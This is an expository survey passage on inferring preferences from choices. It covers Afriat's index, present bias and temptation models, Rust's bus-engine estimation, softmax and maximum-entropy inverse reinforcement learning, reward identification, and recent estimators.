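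In the original example, the week 2 bundle cost 80% of what the person spent in week 1, and the week 1 bundle cost 90% of what they spent in week 2. Both comparisons count when $e$ is 0.9 or more. Just below 0.9, the second no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.9. The purchases become consistent if we allow that the person may have overlooked a better bundle costing between 90% and 100% of their week 2 budget. This allowance resembles the bounded shortfall used in reinforcement learning, but it is measured in money, so the analyst does not need to know the utility function first.

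*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) calls the index the most common measure in applied work but says its motivation is not always well understood. One interpretation is that the person reached their chosen level of utility but overpaid for it. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another, in which people cannot tell similar bundles apart. An index of 0.9 is compatible with either. The most serious inconsistency also sets the index for the whole record, so it does not distinguish one inconsistent week from a hundred. Some researchers instead look for the largest consistent subset of the purchases, but that method discards a purchase even when it violates the axiom by only a penny.

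### What makes optimality testable

The contradiction between the two weeks depended on assuming that the person wants more. Someone indifferent between all bundles could have bought either one in either week. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, so "optimal for some utility function" excludes nothing. It starts to exclude some sets of purchases once we assume that, for any bundle, the person would prefer some slightly different one. Also requiring the utility function to be continuous, concave and strictly increasing excludes no more.

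Other restrictions do make a difference. In an example from the same survey, a consumer buys claims that pay out in one of two equally likely states of the world. A claim on the first state costs 2 and a claim on the second costs 1. The consumer buys one claim on the first state, although the same money would have bought two claims on the second. A single purchase cannot violate the generalised axiom. But an even chance of 2 is better than an even chance of 1, and requiring utility to respect that ordering rules out the purchase.

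Demonstrations have the same problem, since a reward that is always zero makes every action optimal. Ruling out ties does not solve it, because a reward of 0 for whatever the person did in each state and −1 for everything else makes any fixed habit the only optimal policy. Outside evidence about the person's goal can make the claim that demonstrations are optimal testable, as with the tennis players. So can requiring the same reward to explain behaviour in several tasks, provided the person's goals are the same in each.

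### Plans that later selves abandon

Afriat's test treats each purchase as a separate choice from a budget. A demonstration, however, is a sequence of choices. Using the Bellman equation for the best policy to value an action today adds the assumption that the person will choose tomorrow whatever is best by today's preferences.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan they can, and then meets no surprises, will carry it out. The answer was that generally they will not. Suppose a person weights a reward by a factor $\lambda$ that depends on how far away it is. In 1956 they decide how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958, and the weight of the later year relative to the earlier one is $\lambda(2)/\lambda(1)$. When 1957 arrives, the relative weight has become $\lambda(1)/\lambda(0)$. The person sticks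 to every such plan only if the ratio is the same at all distances, which requires

$$\lambda(t)=k^t$$

for some constant $k$. This is the exponential discounting built into the Markov decision process.

The conflict comes from the extra weight that a date gains by being near, though the reward itself can still depend on the date. In Strotz's example, a person may look forward to champagne on their birthday more than on any other day. This causes no conflict, because the birthday is just as special when they think about it a year ahead as a week ahead.

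Strotz supposed that most people start life giving too much weight to the near future and that upbringing trains some of them out of it. His evidence was everyday observation, such as people resolving to start saving next month and shops selling on credit with nothing due for two months. He conceded that people also have other reasons to buy on credit.

Economists call people naive if they don't notice that their actions diverge from their plans, and so keep making plans that they later abandon. Sophisticated people foresee the problem and may restrict their own future options, as people did by joining Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest. If they can't restrict their options, they choose the best plan among those they will follow.

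### An example with present bias

The most common modern model multiplies all future rewards by an additional factor $\beta$, called present bias. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the noise parameter with the same symbol. If $\beta$ is one half and there is no other discounting, a reward is worth its full amount now and half that amount at any later time.

At time 0, the person considers taking 6 at time 1 or waiting for 10 at time 2. Both rewards are in the future, so they count for half their value, 3 and 5, and the person plans to wait. At time 1, the 6 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5, so the person takes the 6.

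Now try to explain this with a single exponential discount factor $\gamma$. The plan requires

$$10\gamma^2>6\gamma,\quad\text{so}\quad\gamma>0.6$$

and the act requires

$$6>10\gamma,\quad\text{so}\quad\gamma<0.6$$

No value of $\gamma$ satisfies both. At 0.6 the two options tie at both times, so discounting explains neither preference. Adding softmax noise does not help, because waiting is the more probable choice at both times for any $\gamma$ above 0.6, and taking the 6 is more probable at both times for any $\gamma$ below 0.6.

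A demonstration usually records what a person did but not what they had planned to do. An analyst who sees only that the person took 6 rather than 10 one period later can fit any discount factor below 0.6, and might settle on 0.5. With that factor, 10 in three periods' time is worth 1.25, so a program acting for the person would give it up for 2 now. But the person values it at 5 and would refuse the trade.

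Sometimes actions alone do reveal the inconsistency. Suppose the person can also take 4 at time 0, which ends the episode. A naive person expects to wait for the 10, which is worth 5 to them at time 0, so they turn down the 4. At time 1 they take the 6 instead. An exponential discounter who prefers the 6 to the 10 at time 1 must have a $\gamma$ below 0.6. At time 0 they would value the 6 and the 10 at less than 3.6 each, so they would have taken the 4. No exponential discounter would therefore make both of the naive person's choices.

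A sophisticated person knows at time 0 that they will later take the 6, which is worth only 3 to them now, so they take the 4. An exponential discounter with any discount factor below about 0.63 would also take the 4, so the sophisticated person's foresight makes their present bias harder to detect. If the 6 were unavailable, the same person would turn down the 4 and wait for the 10, which is worth 5 to them at time 0. They would therefore pay up to 1 at time 0 to remove the 6, whereas an exponential discounter would pay nothing. This makes choices about commitment better evidence of present bias than choices between rewards, and econometricians who estimate present bias from field data need some variation of this kind.

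The sophisticated person's behaviour follows from two equations where the Bellman equation has one. If $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $a^*(s)$ is the action the person will take in state $s$, then

$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\beta\gamma V(s')\big]$$

$$V(s)=r\big(s,a^*(s)\big)+\gamma V(s')$$

When $\beta=1$, the chosen action also maximises $V$, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation, with its maximum. If $\beta$ is smaller, the person chooses the action that maximises a different quantity from $V$, though $V$ is what their earlier selves care about. Inverse reinforcement learning that uses the ordinary equation then has to account for the difference by distorting the reward or the discount factor.

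In some settings, naive and sophisticated people follow the same plan and never revise it, even though their tastes change over time. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such plans effectively consistent and derives Afriat-style tests for them. A record without broken plans is therefore not enough to show that a person's tastes stayed the same.

### Consistency as a requirement of rationality

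Discounting is not the only reason people break plans. Shefrin (2025) also describes people who decide in advance which risks they will accept, then change their minds as events unfold. For example, someone might prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, but a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Suppose this person has a 25% chance of getting to choose between the certain 3,000 and the 80% gamble. They plan to take the gamble, because beforehand it amounts to a 20% chance of 4,000 overall. If they get to choose, they take the certain 3,000 instead.

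The economist Peter Hammond argued that rational behaviour excludes such reversals. He represented a decision as a tree of choices and chance events, with consequences at the tips. If two trees offer the same possible consequences, a rational person should choose the same ones in both. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes his conclusion that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

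The present-biased person violates this principle. If they must commit at time 0 to receiving 4 now, 6 at time 1 or 10 at time 2, they choose the 10. If they can decide at each step instead, a naive person ends up with 6 and a sophisticated one with 4.

Hammond used the principle to derive expected utility theory, in which people rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of their utilities. In *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank revisit how much of the standard theory of rational choice it can justify. Part of that theory is the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same chance of a third should not change which one a person prefers. The person in the gambling example violates this axiom. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an exposition of the theorems, explains that they concern a rule for every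 choice point of every possible decision tree, and that some of the features they depend on are built into the framework without argument.

These results describe what consistent choice requires, so they are not evidence that any particular demonstrator chooses consistently. A person can also follow the principle without having stable tastes. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which people carry out an earlier plan because they adopted it. A resolute version of the present-biased person would wait for the 10 at time 1 while still tempted by the 6, and to an observer would look patient.

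### Temptation without a change of preference

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the desire for commitment without supposing that preferences change. In their example, someone prefers in the morning to eat a vegetarian lunch but knows that a hamburger will tempt them at lunchtime. They would rather go to a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish than to one that serves both. The value of a menu $A$ is

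$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

where $u$ measures how good a meal is when there is no temptation and $v$ measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the meal with the highest $u+v$. The difference between the temptation of the most tempting meal and that of the meal they choose is the cost of self-control.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has $u=5$ and $v=0$, and the hamburger has $u=1$ and $v=3$. The vegetarian dish has the higher sum, 5 against 4, so the person resists the hamburger. The menu with both dishes is worth $5-3=2$, compared with 5 for the vegetarian dish alone and 1 for the hamburger alone. If the hamburger's temptation $v$ rises to 5, its sum becomes 6, so the person eats it. The menu with both dishes is then worth only 1, the same as the hamburger alone.

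Someone who resists hamburgers with difficulty and someone who has never liked them would have the same record of vegetarian lunches. When the first person gives in, inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the lunches that they prefer hamburgers, because lunchtime choices reveal $u+v$. To learn $u$, an observer has to watch how that person chooses restaurants.

The model depends on an axiom called set betweenness. Under this axiom, if one menu is at least as good as another, combining the two gives a menu that ranks between them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in 2008 that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For instance, someone may manage to resist either crisps or chocolate on its own but find it much harder to resist the two together, so the combined menu is worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that cumulative and random temptations can violate the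 axiom, and say they exclude them to stay close to the standard model.

When temptation is too strong to resist, Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) shows that in finite settings their approach can also reproduce any behaviour that the time-inconsistent models generate. The two theories still differ on what is good for the person. In Strotz's theory, a change is a clear improvement only if every self gains, so removing an option can never be a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, removing a temptation that the person would rather not face makes them unambiguously better off. Because the behaviour is the same under both theories, observing more of it cannot show which is right about what is good for the person.

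### Whether choice defines what is good for the chooser

Suppose someone must choose for the present-biased person between 6 at time 1 and 10 at time 2. The person's choices support either answer. Strotz thought that respecting a consumer's wishes had no meaning here, because a person over time is in effect many individuals with competing interests. He suggested trusting the judgements people make while all the dates are still some way off, which would favour the 10, but he considered the ethical questions unanswered and perhaps unanswerable.

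*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to use choices even when they conflict. It separates the available options from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of the decision, the order of the options or which one is the default. These conditions can affect the choice but should not affect an outsider's judgement of what is better. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. The resulting ranking has no cycles, and it is the most discriminating ranking under which none of the person's choices counts as a mistake.

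The ranking does not say whether 6 or 10 is better here, because the person chooses each of them at some point. A later reward has to be much larger before it wins outright. For a single reward $R$ arriving $n$ periods after the 6, with no discounting apart from present bias, their result for sophisticated people gives the condition

$$\beta^n R>6$$

With $\beta$ at one half, a reward must exceed 12 to rank above 6 at time 1 if it comes one period later, and 24 if it comes two periods later. The person at time 1 values 20 at time 3 as 10, so they would choose it over 6 if those were the only options. Suppose they could also take 11 at time 2. They know they would take the 11 when the time came, and it is worth only 5.5 to them at time 1, so they take the 6. They have then chosen 6 with 20 available, so the ranking cannot place the 20 above the 6.

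The ambiguity grows quickly with the delay. If a period is one day and $\beta$ is 0.95, a reward 60 days away must be about 22 times as large as an immediate one to count as unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases their criterion may be useful only over short horizons. They allow the analyst to make it more decisive by excluding some choices. If the analyst excludes decisions made at time 1, on the ground that people lose self-control when a reward is close, the 10 counts as better. If the analyst excludes decisions made at time 0, on the ground that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, the 6 counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle which decisions to exclude.

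Deciding where to draw the line between options and ancillary conditions also requires judgement. If every detail of a decision counted as part of the option, each option would appear in only one decision, and no choice would be informative about any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, but the moment the person chose it would not. They recognise that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

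The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin raise the more basic objection that choices alone cannot identify what a person prefers. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their criterion does not need to identify preferences. In their view, choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying objective. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), Bernheim adds that the main alternatives, which equate welfare with well-being, have serious conceptual problems of their own.

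The reply will not satisfy anyone who values choices because people usually know what is good for them. Someone who always turns right in state B of the two-step problem, purely from habit, unambiguously chooses right over left under every condition. Unless the analyst has an independent reason to exclude those choices, turning right is better for that person by definition under this criterion, even though they give up 8 units of reward each time.

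## How econometricians estimate preferences by assuming optimal choice

Afriat's test shows whether any stable preferences could explain a record of purchases. To predict how people would respond to an untried policy, economists need estimates of the preferences themselves. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. Gillingham's team found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

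Econometricians often estimate preferences with a dynamic discrete choice model. They assume that people choose optimally in a Markov decision process, part of which the econometricians cannot see, and search for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust argued that Zurcher had the time and the incentive to learn to choose well, because he had more than 20 years' experience and could lose his job if he performed badly.

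Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Keeping an engine with mileage $x$ costs $c(x)$ that month, including maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing the engine costs a fixed amount and returns the mileage to zero. Rust had 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses but no data on running costs or breakdowns, so he had to infer the running costs from the replacements.

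If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. According to its full records, the company replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust explained the spread by assuming that Zurcher knew things the records left out. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running badly, or the workshop might have had no free service bay. Rust calls the alternative of adding a random error to the rule "internally inconsistent", because it assumes both that Zurcher always chose optimally and that he randomly failed to.

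### Softmax choice from unseen shocks

Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ gives a reward of $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The person sees the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ before choosing, but the analyst never does. The person always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, but the choice looks random to the analyst because the shocks differ from one visit to $s$ to the next.

The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the shocks. Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices, and assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. At a noise level of 1, the chance that such a shock is below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$, and its density is $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$. (Rust also shifts the shocks so that they average zero, which does not affect the choice.)

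If the shock to action $a$ is $z$, the person chooses $a$ when the shock to every other action $b$ is below $Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)+z$. Multiplying the chances of these events by the density of $z$, and adding up over all values of $z$, gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-z}\exp\Big(-e^{-z}\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)}\Big)\,dz$$

Substituting $u=e^{-z}$ turns this into a simple exponential integral:

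$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int_0^{\infty}\exp\Big(-u\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)}\Big)\,du=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

This is softmax choice. For any other noise level $\sigma$, the formula divides the Q-values by $\sigma$. Other shock distributions lead to other formulas, and some, such as the normal distribution, have no simple formula.

The person also knows that they will see new shocks in the next state and choose the best action given those. The average value of that future choice is the logarithm of a sum, so the Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

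$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)$$

This formula gave B its value of about 10.9 at $\sigma=5$ in the two-step problem. The 0.9 above the reward of 10 for turning left comes from the occasions when the shocks make turning right the better choice.

These formulas hold only if this month's shocks are independent of next month's once the mileage is known. Rust acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. It would fail if Zurcher knew that an engine had a chronic fault.

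### Testing whether Zurcher looked ahead

Rust estimated the model with a "nested fixed point" algorithm. For each trial set of costs, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to get the probability of every recorded decision. An outer loop adjusts the costs to make those decisions more probable. On an IBM PC, each evaluation of the full data took about four minutes.

Costs can be estimated from choices only relative to the noise level, but Zurcher also supplied the actual cost of a replacement, so the estimates can be converted to dollars. The table is based on the assumptions that running costs rise linearly with mileage and that the monthly discount factor is 0.9999.

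| | Newer buses (1979–83) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated cost of replacement, in noise units | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Estimated rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, in noise units | 0.0048 | 0.0023 |
| The same rise in dollars | $3.91 | $1.71 |

The newer engines cost about 25% more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them about 57,600 miles sooner on average. This is optimal only if their running costs rise faster, and Rust estimated that they rise more than twice as fast. But he had no data on running costs to check this against, so the estimate depends on assuming that Zurcher had a sound reason to replace them sooner.

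Rust also fitted a myopic model, with a discount factor of 0, in which Zurcher considers only the current month's costs. Running costs have to be much higher in this model to explain why he ever replaced an engine. A newer bus at 200,000 miles costs about $5,000 a month more to run than one with a new engine in the myopic model, compared with about $156 a month more in the forward-looking model.

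The forward-looking model fitted better. The p-value for the myopic model was 0.029 for the newer buses, 0.053 for the 1975 buses and about 0.0004 for all of them together. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, re-processed the mileage data and obtained 0.078 for the 1975 buses. A later correction to the replication lowered this to 0.052.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the shape of the cost function. The next table combines Rust's results for the two groups of buses, with separate costs for each group. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the forward-looking and myopic models.

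| Running costs as a function of mileage | Test statistic | p-value for the myopic model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.5 | 0.004 |
| Square root | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Cubic | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Any function | 0 | 1 |

With a flexible enough cost function, the myopic model fits as well as the forward-looking one. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends mostly on the assumption that costs follow a simple curve. Rust preferred linear and square-root cost functions because they were simple and agreed with what was known about bus maintenance. Data on actual running costs would be a much stronger test, since the two models' estimates of those costs differ by thousands of dollars a month.

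The same flexibility makes it hard to test whether Zurcher chose optimally. If he had replaced engines with 150,000 miles unusually often out of superstition, some cost function would have made that optimal too.

### Maximum entropy and the meaning of the noise

Machine learning researchers reached the same formulas without unseen shocks. In maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the person gets a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. In each state, they choose the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ that maximise

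$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The second part, including its minus sign, is $\sigma$ times the entropy of the choice. At the maximum, $Q(s,a)-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ has the same value for every action, so each probability is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives $\sigma\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, the value in the soft Bellman equation. Kang proves that the two models give the same Q-values and policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

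Brian Ziebart and colleagues originally justified the method differently, as a way for the analyst to avoid unsupported assumptions. The analyst lists features that might matter, such as distance driven, then picks the highest-entropy policy among those that match the demonstrators' average totals for these features. The result is again a softmax policy, with the same reward weights that maximise the probability of the data. On this reading, the randomness represents the analyst's ignorance and need not be something the demonstrator wants.

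Rawat and Rust question why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They cite Matějka and McKay, who derive softmax from a cost of acquiring information about the options. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, treats randomness in choices as error and uses the Boltzmann-rational version of softmax.

The choice of interpretation matters when a program will act for the person. In state B with $\sigma=5$, the person turns left 83% of the time. A program that always turns left gives them 10.

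| Reading of the randomness | Value of the person's own choices | Effect of a program that always turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Information the analyst cannot see | 10.9 | loses 0.9 |
| A taste for randomising | 10.9 | loses 0.9 |
| Error | 8.7 | gains 1.3 |

To decide between these interpretations, the analyst needs evidence beyond the recorded choices, such as what the person could see at the time.

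### From choice frequencies to Q-values

Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the softmax formula can be run backwards. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

The right-hand side contains only the noise level and choice probabilities, which analysts can estimate by counting. They can also use those probabilities to calculate the value of what follows each action, so they do not have to solve the whole decision problem again for every trial reward, as they would with the nested fixed point algorithm. This loses some precision because the counts give only noisy estimates of the probabilities.

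Suppose a demonstrator in B turns right three times in four. With $\sigma=1$, the inversion gives

$$Q(B,\text{right})-Q(B,\text{left})=\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\log 3\approx1.10$$

The analyst concludes that right is worth 1.10 more than left, when left is actually worth 8 more.

More data only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 visits to B, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. With 10,000 visits, it narrows to between 1.05 and 1.14.

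A demonstrator who always turns left causes a different problem, because the ratio is then infinite and the inversion gives no finite difference. The method therefore needs people to take every action sometimes, which a strictly optimal demonstrator would do only if the actions were equally good.

### Why many rewards fit equally well

The inversion gives differences between Q-values, and each Q-value combines the immediate reward with expected future rewards. Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator, the analyst cannot fully separate the two.

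With $\sigma=1$, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability, $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, always fits the observed choices perfectly. In B, right then has a reward of −0.29 and left has −1.39. Their exponentials, 0.75 and 0.25, add up to 1, so the soft value of B is $\log 1=0$. Every other state also has a soft value of 0, so future states add nothing to the value of any action, and softmax choice reproduces the observed probabilities exactly.

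This works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, including habits and superstitions. So unless the analyst restricts the reward, choices in a single unchanging environment can test neither softmax choice nor strict optimality.

Many other rewards fit just as well. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

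Every Q-value in state $s$ then rises by $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between actions stay the same, and so does behaviour. Ng and colleagues described this change in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities with the same transitions and discount factor, they differ only by a change of this kind, which therefore accounts for all the ambiguity.

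In the two-step problem, let $\Phi$ be 6 in B and 0 elsewhere. The reward for left rises from 10 to 16, and the reward for right rises from 2 to 8. The reward for going from A falls from 0 to $-0.9\times6=-5.4$. Going is still worth 9, since $-5.4+0.9\times16=9$. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the person dislikes going to B but likes the rewards there a lot, or doesn't mind going and likes those rewards a little less.

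### Fixing the reward of one action

The example has four unknown rewards, but the record provides only two independent probabilities, one for each state. The usual remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state, which supplies the two missing numbers. Let $a_s$ be the action with the known reward. With $\sigma=1$, the value of each state satisfies

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s')$$

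The analyst can solve this equation for $V$, the only unknown. The choice frequencies then give the Q-values of the other actions, and subtracting the discounted future value from each Q-value gives that action's reward.

The estimated reward depends on the values the analyst fixes for the other rewards. In the IQ-Learn example, people went from A half the time and turned right in B three times in four. Fixing the rewards for stopping and turning right at their true values gave an estimated reward of 1.9 for going. Analysts often fix those two rewards at zero instead, which gives an estimate of −0.26. Both sets of rewards fit the choices perfectly.

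Kang calls this step a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because setting the number to the wrong value does no harm if the analyst only wants to describe behaviour in the same environment, but can distort predictions of behaviour in a new one.

In some settings, researchers can assume a believable reward for one of the choices. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), as described by Rawat and Rust, studied readers of serial fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. The researchers assigned quitting a reward of zero, since a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. The corresponding assumption in the bus study is that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. If worn-out engines had a lower scrap value, the difference would distort the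 estimated running costs.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is designed to learn the reward without fixing any action. It trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated steps from those generated by a program, and the classifier's score combines a reward term with a term for the potential $\Phi$. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely in an environment without chance transitions, the score equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which the choice frequencies already provide. Separating the reward from the potential also requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions involve no chance, and that the states be suitably connected.

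### Which predictions survive

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. The table compares the true rewards in the two-step problem with the altered rewards from the example above, where $\Phi$ is 6 in B. It leaves out noise, and stopping is worth 4 throughout.

| Change to the problem | Value of going, true rewards | Value of going, altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
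| The left turn is closed | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Going earns 1 more | 10 | 10 |
| The reward for going doubles | 9 | 3.6 |
| Going reaches B only half the time | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 5 | 2.6 |

The two sets of rewards predict the same choice when an option disappears or when a reward rises by a known amount. After the last three changes, the person goes under the true rewards but stops under the altered ones. A reward estimated in one city can therefore fit drivers' behaviour there perfectly and still lead a self-driving car to make wrong choices on rural roads, where the transitions differ.

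*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that altering the reward with a potential changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference in value between two policies therefore does not depend on which reward the analyst picks from those that fit the observed choices. The analyst can use $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the reward, without fixing the reward of any action. This holds only if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

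The result also holds only if the demonstrator follows the softmax model. For the person who turns right three times in four, it implies that always turning right is better than always turning left by 1.10 per visit to B. This conclusion needs no normalisation, but it is wrong by more than 9.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied more broadly which predictions are safe. Rawat and Rust quote their conclusion as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". Some experimental evidence supports the optimism. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model using only the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such a success is better evidence for a model than a close fit to the data used to estimate it.

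### Discount factors and beliefs

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the discount factor. If people in A go half the time, and stopping and right are fixed at their true values, the estimated reward for going is 1.9 at $\gamma=0.9$, 3.1 at $\gamma=0.4$ and 4 at $\gamma=0$. Each combination fits equally well, for the same reason that a model of Zurcher as myopic could fit the bus data when its cost function was flexible.

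Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that certain restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor. For example, suppose another starting state, C, has the same immediate rewards for stopping and going as A, but going from C reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends the episode. Any difference in how often people go must then come from the value they place on the future. If they go 50% of the time from A and 26% from C, and the analyst fixes the reward for right at 2, the discount factor is 0.9. If the analyst fixes that reward at 4 instead, the same percentages imply a discount factor of 0.48. Comparing A and C therefore gives the correct discount factor only if the value of reaching B is also correct.

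Yao and colleagues (2024) take another approach and show that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors.

Present bias is harder to detect in such data. The choices of a naive person who turned down 4 and later settled for 6 were inconsistent with any exponential discount factor only because the rewards were known. If the analyst also has to estimate the rewards, a reward of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ fits those choices perfectly. Evidence of present bias therefore has to come from known rewards, choices about commitment, or some other restriction on what the rewards can be.

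The models also usually assume rational expectations. Rust used the records to estimate the distribution of monthly mileage per bus and assumed that Zurcher expected the same distribution. This lets the analyst estimate beliefs from data on what happened, without asking anyone what they expected.

Suppose that people in A go half the time, the noise level is 1, and going always leads to B. An analyst who knows the rewards of stopping and of both turns, and assumes rational expectations, infers that going itself has a reward of −5, and would conclude that people dislike going. Another analyst, who knows that going has a reward of zero, infers that people expect to reach B only 44% of the time, and would conclude that they need better information. Knowing the rewards makes it possible to estimate beliefs, as it did with the tennis players.

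### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work makes these models practical for problems with many states, where solving the soft Bellman equation exactly takes too long and the analyst may not be able to estimate the transition probabilities.

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combine the Hotz–Miller approach with temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Their estimator uses recorded steps from one state to the next instead of explicit transition probabilities. It also corrects for errors in estimated future value, which would otherwise distort the estimated preferences.

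Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, speed up an older method that estimates values by simulating long sequences of choices. Their method updates every state and action in a simulated sequence, whereas the older one updates only the starting point. Each update uses the current estimate for the next step instead of waiting for the sequence to end. In a simulated problem with about 5.77 million states, the new method was 6 to 14 times as fast as the older one.

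GLADIUS, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), uses neural networks and needs neither transition probabilities nor a separate first estimate of the choice frequencies. It looks for Q-values that make the recorded choices probable and also satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The second requirement is difficult to check from a log, because each recorded step shows only one of the states that could have followed. If $\delta$ is the true error in the Bellman equation for an action and $\hat\delta$ is the error calculated from one recorded next state, then

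$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\delta^{\,2}\big]=\delta^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Suppose going reaches B, worth 10, half the time, and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. The variance of the next value is 25, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the average squared error is 20.25 even when every Q-value is correct. A network trained to minimise this error can reduce it by estimating values for the possible next states that are closer together than the true values, and more data do not remove this distortion.

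GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, uses that prediction to estimate the variance, and subtracts that variance from the squared error. The method still fixes the reward of one action in each state so that it has a known reward to use in the Bellman equation. It then calculates the other rewards from the fitted Q-values. If the networks can represent the true functions, the error is guaranteed to shrink as the data and training steps increase. Rawat and Rust describe this as the first such guarantee for methods that minimise the squared Bellman error.

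*Efficient Inference* instead addresses how uncertain the results are. Flexible machine-learning estimates of a policy tend to bias whatever the analyst calculates from them. The paper derives corrections that remove most of this bias and give valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the gain from switching policies.

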